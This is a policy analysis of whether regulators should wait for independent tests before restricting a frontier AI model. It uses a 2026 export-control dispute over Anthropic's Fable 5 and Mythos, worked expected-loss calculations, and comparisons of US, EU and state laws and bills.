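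Some of the officials' concerns were more about who had access to Mythos than about what it could do. The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access, then learned that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic took days to name the extra recipients, and officials began considering export controls then, weeks before Amazon's warning. A person close to Anthropic disputed that it had withheld a name, and said the government first threatened export controls on 12 June.

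An official told the Post that, before lifting the controls, the administration wanted stronger protections on Fable 5 and a full account of who had received Mythos. Independent evaluators could have tested the protections, but identifying the recipients required an audit of Anthropic's access records. A regulator therefore has to establish that a test would provide the information it needs before deciding whether to wait for the results.

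### Reviewing every model

A government that reviewed every frontier model before release would less often have to choose between testing and acting. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the centre-left American think tank Third Way, proposes such reviews. Sexton compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the government vets before the public can use them. He wants an independent evaluation to determine whether a model is safe to release, and he wants the reviewers to have access to classified information. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get models first, and any decision to block a model would be temporary and as reversible as possible.

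Sexton considers two kinds of reviewer. CAISI could do the work with a budget of at least $100 million a year, but this would concentrate power in the executive branch, which could use it for reasons other than safety. Licensed private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the companies they audit would pay them, which could make them lenient. The auditors would also find it harder to get classified information.

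A universal review would treat companies more evenly, but it would also delay harmless models. Suppose evaluators review 20 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and their test is right 90% of the time for both kinds. On average, it would let 0.2 dangerous models through and block 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones, so half of the blocked models would be harmless. If each review took 30 days, the 18 harmless models would together lose 540 days of use even if the test made no mistakes.

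The review also couldn't replace monitoring after release. The government had tested Fable 5 before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found something new. Sexton accepts this, and calls a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

### Doubts about judging the model at all

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, would put less weight on the model itself. He told Bracy that policymakers should regulate the harms that AI causes in particular sectors and look at the people and safeguards around a system. On this view, a regulator can conclude little from a test result, good or bad, because the same model may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a hospital that installs security updates within a day faces less risk from a given model than one that takes a year.

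The Decoder objected more narrowly that a successful jailbreak is weak grounds for prohibition, since anyone familiar with AI models knows that they can be hacked. The useful questions, on this view, are how serious the breach is and how quickly the developer responds. For the same reason, a regulator has little basis for clearing a model just because testers failed to find a jailbreak.

Venkatasubramanian nevertheless called for independent testing, because he did not think companies' blog posts about their own tests were enough. His approach works best for harms that appear gradually enough for a sector's regulator to respond, and less well for a biological weapon, where the first harm could be catastrophic. Given these doubts, it is more defensible for a regulator to treat a test as evidence that changes the odds, and ask whether the change is large enough to alter its decision.

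### An example with numbers

Let p be the chance that a model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. H is the daily harm if it does, and C is the daily cost of withdrawing it if it does not. A government that wants to minimise the expected loss should restrict the model when:

pH > (1 − p)C

Suppose p is 0.1, H is 20 and C is 1. Leaving the model on sale has an expected loss of 2 a day, and withdrawing it has an expected loss of 0.9 a day, so the government should restrict the model even though it is probably harmless. With these values of H and C, restriction is the better choice whenever p is above about 4.8% (1/21).

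Now suppose an independent test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. The chance that the model is dangerous after each result is:

after a positive result: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

after a negative result: (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012

After a positive result, the loss would be 10 a day if the model stayed on sale and 0.5 if it were withdrawn, so the government should keep the restriction. After a negative result, the losses are about 0.24 and 0.99 respectively, so the government should lift the restriction. The best decision also depends on H, as the table shows for the same p, C and test.

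| Daily harm H | While the test runs | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Leave on sale | Leave on sale | Leave on sale |
| 1 to 9 | Leave on sale | Restrict | Leave on sale |
| 9 to 81 | Restrict | Keep restricted | Lift |
| Above 81 | Restrict | Keep restricted | Keep restricted |

In the top and bottom rows, the test can't change the decision. An official who believes H is 100 has no reason to lift the restriction after a negative result, because the test misses one dangerous model in ten. If it missed only one in a hundred, a negative result would justify lifting the restriction for any H below 810. People who think the potential harm is enormous should therefore ask for a more sensitive test, and those who think it is trivial have no reason to wait for any test.

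In the June dispute, Anthropic argued that p was close to zero, officials emphasised H, and the security experts who signed the open letter emphasised C. Nobody appears to have published estimates of all three. Besides lost revenue, C includes the damage attackers can do through flaws that defenders would have repaired with the model's help.

### How the length of the test matters

If the daily costs stay constant, a longer test raises the expected cost of both options but doesn't change the decision. In the original example, the expected cost over a seven-day test is 6.3 if the regulator restricts the model and 14 if it leaves the model on sale. Over a 30-day test, the figures are 27 and 60.

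A shutdown may also have a one-off cost, such as broken contracts, which we can suppose is 5. The government would shut the model down after a positive result anyway, so acting early adds this cost only if the test turns out negative, which happens 82% of the time. The expected extra cost is therefore 4.1. Restriction saves 1.1 a day, so acting first makes sense only if the results are at least four days away.

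The harm from withdrawing the model may also grow with the backlog of repairs. Suppose C starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 a day. On the 14th day, the expected harm from keeping the model off the market (0.9 × 2.3 ≈ 2.07) would exceed the expected harm from leaving it on sale (2). If the test had still produced no result by then, the government should lift the restriction.

Irreversible releases call for more caution. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, after which any harm would last for the rest of the year. Releasing the model immediately creates an expected harm of 36.5H (0.1 × 365 × H). If the developer instead tests it for 30 days and releases it only after a negative result, the lost use averages about 57, and the dangerous models that the test misses add 3.35H in expected harm. Testing first is better if H is above about 1.7. For the closed model, taking it off the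 market during the test was worthwhile only if H was at least 9.

### A provisional restriction

A government that acts before independent results arrive can restrict a model for a short, fixed period and commission a test that finishes before the period ends. In the example, the restriction alone has an expected loss of 0.9 a day. Once the test is complete and the government follows the result, the expected loss falls to 0.29 a day, of which 0.20 comes from dangerous models that the test misses and 0.09 from harmless ones it flags. If nobody arranges the test, the expected loss stays about three times as high.

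Lutnick's June letter had no such arrangement. Bloomberg reported that it required licences "until further notice". The controls lasted only 18 days, but Anthropic's customers could not have known this on 12 June. The letter also did not give Anthropic specific details of the government's concern. A provisional order could instead name an evaluator, the capability in question and the result that would end the restriction. It could also exempt vetted defenders from the start, which would lower C. Lutnick did something similar on 26 June when he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again.

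The order must also specify what happens if the evaluator misses the deadline. For example, the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would let a developer release a covered model if the government did not finish reviewing it in time. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension.

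Automatic release gives officials a reason to finish the review, and stops them from blocking a model by never testing it. However, a developer could benefit from delay by handing over documents or access slowly, so the clock should stop while the developer owes the evaluator either one. An unfinished review also leaves p unchanged, so automatic release may be the wrong default if H is very large. The government could then issue a new order, but it should have to give new reasons.

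Each stage also requires different evidence. With the example's figures, a credible report that raises p above 4.8% is enough to start a short restriction. A permanent restriction requires much more evidence, because C accumulates and the government has had time to investigate. To clear the model, the evaluator has to show that its test would probably have found the danger. If the test caught only 60% of dangerous models, a negative result would leave p at 4.7%, just below the 4.8% threshold. A hurried evaluation with poor elicitation could easily be that weak.

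Marginal capability complicates this because it depends on what both the new model and its rivals can do. A single successful attack can show that the new model has an ability, but showing that its rivals lack it takes a thorough search. Even if a rival fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). But if one rival reliably performs the task, the new model's ability to do it is not unique. In June, evaluators who had the Amazon report could have run a first check of this kind on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 within days.

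Acting quickly could also teach companies that sharing a weakness leads to a shutdown. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order could discourage developers from being open with the government. A provisional order with clear terms for lifting it would reduce this problem, because a developer could expect to get its model back soon if the finding proved minor.

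### What the law requires before action

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule that Lutnick cited in June applies only if there is an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users in certain countries will obtain an item. He also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. As Mayer Brown describes them, neither ground requires an independent test or a comparison with other products.

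The government also did not have to publish its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters privately to chip exporters, often before it issues broader public rules. Secrecy makes sense if a letter names a suspected Chinese buyer, but less so for a product with millions of users, whose developer needs to know what to repair. The order's legal basis is also in more doubt because the department's own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control, though Congress has been considering a bill to change that. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of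 dual-use capability they are for.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk if such an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not repeat the evaluation condition for these stronger measures, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may therefore be able to act before an evaluation is complete, though it would have to defend the decision as proportionate.

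American states have mostly regulated what developers disclose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to wait for an outside test before releasing a model. The 2025 versions of two California bills dealt with auditors. SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers' models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors with rules against conflicts of interest.

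AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, is voluntary. A company could therefore ignore an auditor's warning without breaking the law.

Several bills in Congress would give the government firmer powers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies on licensed private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton notes that the bill never requires anyone to decide whether a model should be released to the public.

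The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Fable 5 was three days old and Amazon's researchers had been testing it, so on a plain reading the bill might not have applied.

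| Rule | Who evaluates | When | Duty to test rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The Commerce Department, by its own methods | Before or after release | None |
| EU AI Act, Commission's powers | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Once the model is on the market | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Under its own published framework | None |
| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | No binding schedule | None that is binding |
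| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA | Up to 60 days before release | None described, but covered rivals would face the same review |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed private auditors | During development and after release | None described |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Department of Homeland Security, from incident reports | After an incident | None described |

A government could comply with any of these rules without knowing whether a model can do anything its rivals can't. This is understandable for laws about absolute danger. But when officials defend an order by saying that one model is more dangerous than the others, as they did in June, the law does not require them to support the comparison.

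The bills may change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws, and would require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Senate negotiators have drafted a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's principles also give the federal government a role in testing. President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects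 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

### Treating rivals alike

Sexton asks whether the administration would have issued a similar order if somebody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. He argues that GPT-5.5 has similar capabilities to Fable 5 but was treated very differently. He cites an article comparing the two models as coding assistants, which is weak evidence that they are similarly capable of cyberattacks. CyberScoop makes a closer comparison with OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and repairs software flaws but was not subject to the June order.

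OpenAI also faced government limits in June. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The date and description match OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could agree to its limits before launch, while Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. This rule treats companies equally in principle, but they can't tell whether it applies to them unless they know how officials measure a model's level.

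When a finding also works on rival models, the decision to restrict all of them or none should depend on what the rivals reproduced. If they reproduced only a harmless demonstration, the government has no reason to restrict any of them, though it may still investigate whether the technique goes further on one model. If several closed models can carry out the same serious attack, the government should require comparable safeguards for all of them by the same date. The required repairs may differ, because one company may already detect and block the attack in its product while another does not.

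The government will often have evidence about only one model at first. It can reasonably restrict that model for a few days while evaluators run the same tasks on its rivals, but the case for restricting only one model weakens with each day that the rivals go untested. The number of problems reported in a model depends partly on how many teams test it. Suppose two models are equally easy to jailbreak, and each outside team independently has a 5% chance of finding a serious technique. If 40 teams test one model and five test the other, the chance of at least one report is 87% for the first (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) and 23% for the second (1 − 0.95⁵). A regulator that acts on reports without checking rivals would penalise the developer that invites more testing.

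The end of the June controls does not settle the question either. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain a restriction while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. That difficulty may have contributed, but Anthropic's new classifier and its commitments to the government could explain the reversal equally well.

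*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could write such standards by identifying the technical parameters that worry it and publishing a control on every model that meets them. To do so, officials would have to state what level they meant when they said that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and choose a test on which the leading models do not all get the maximum score.
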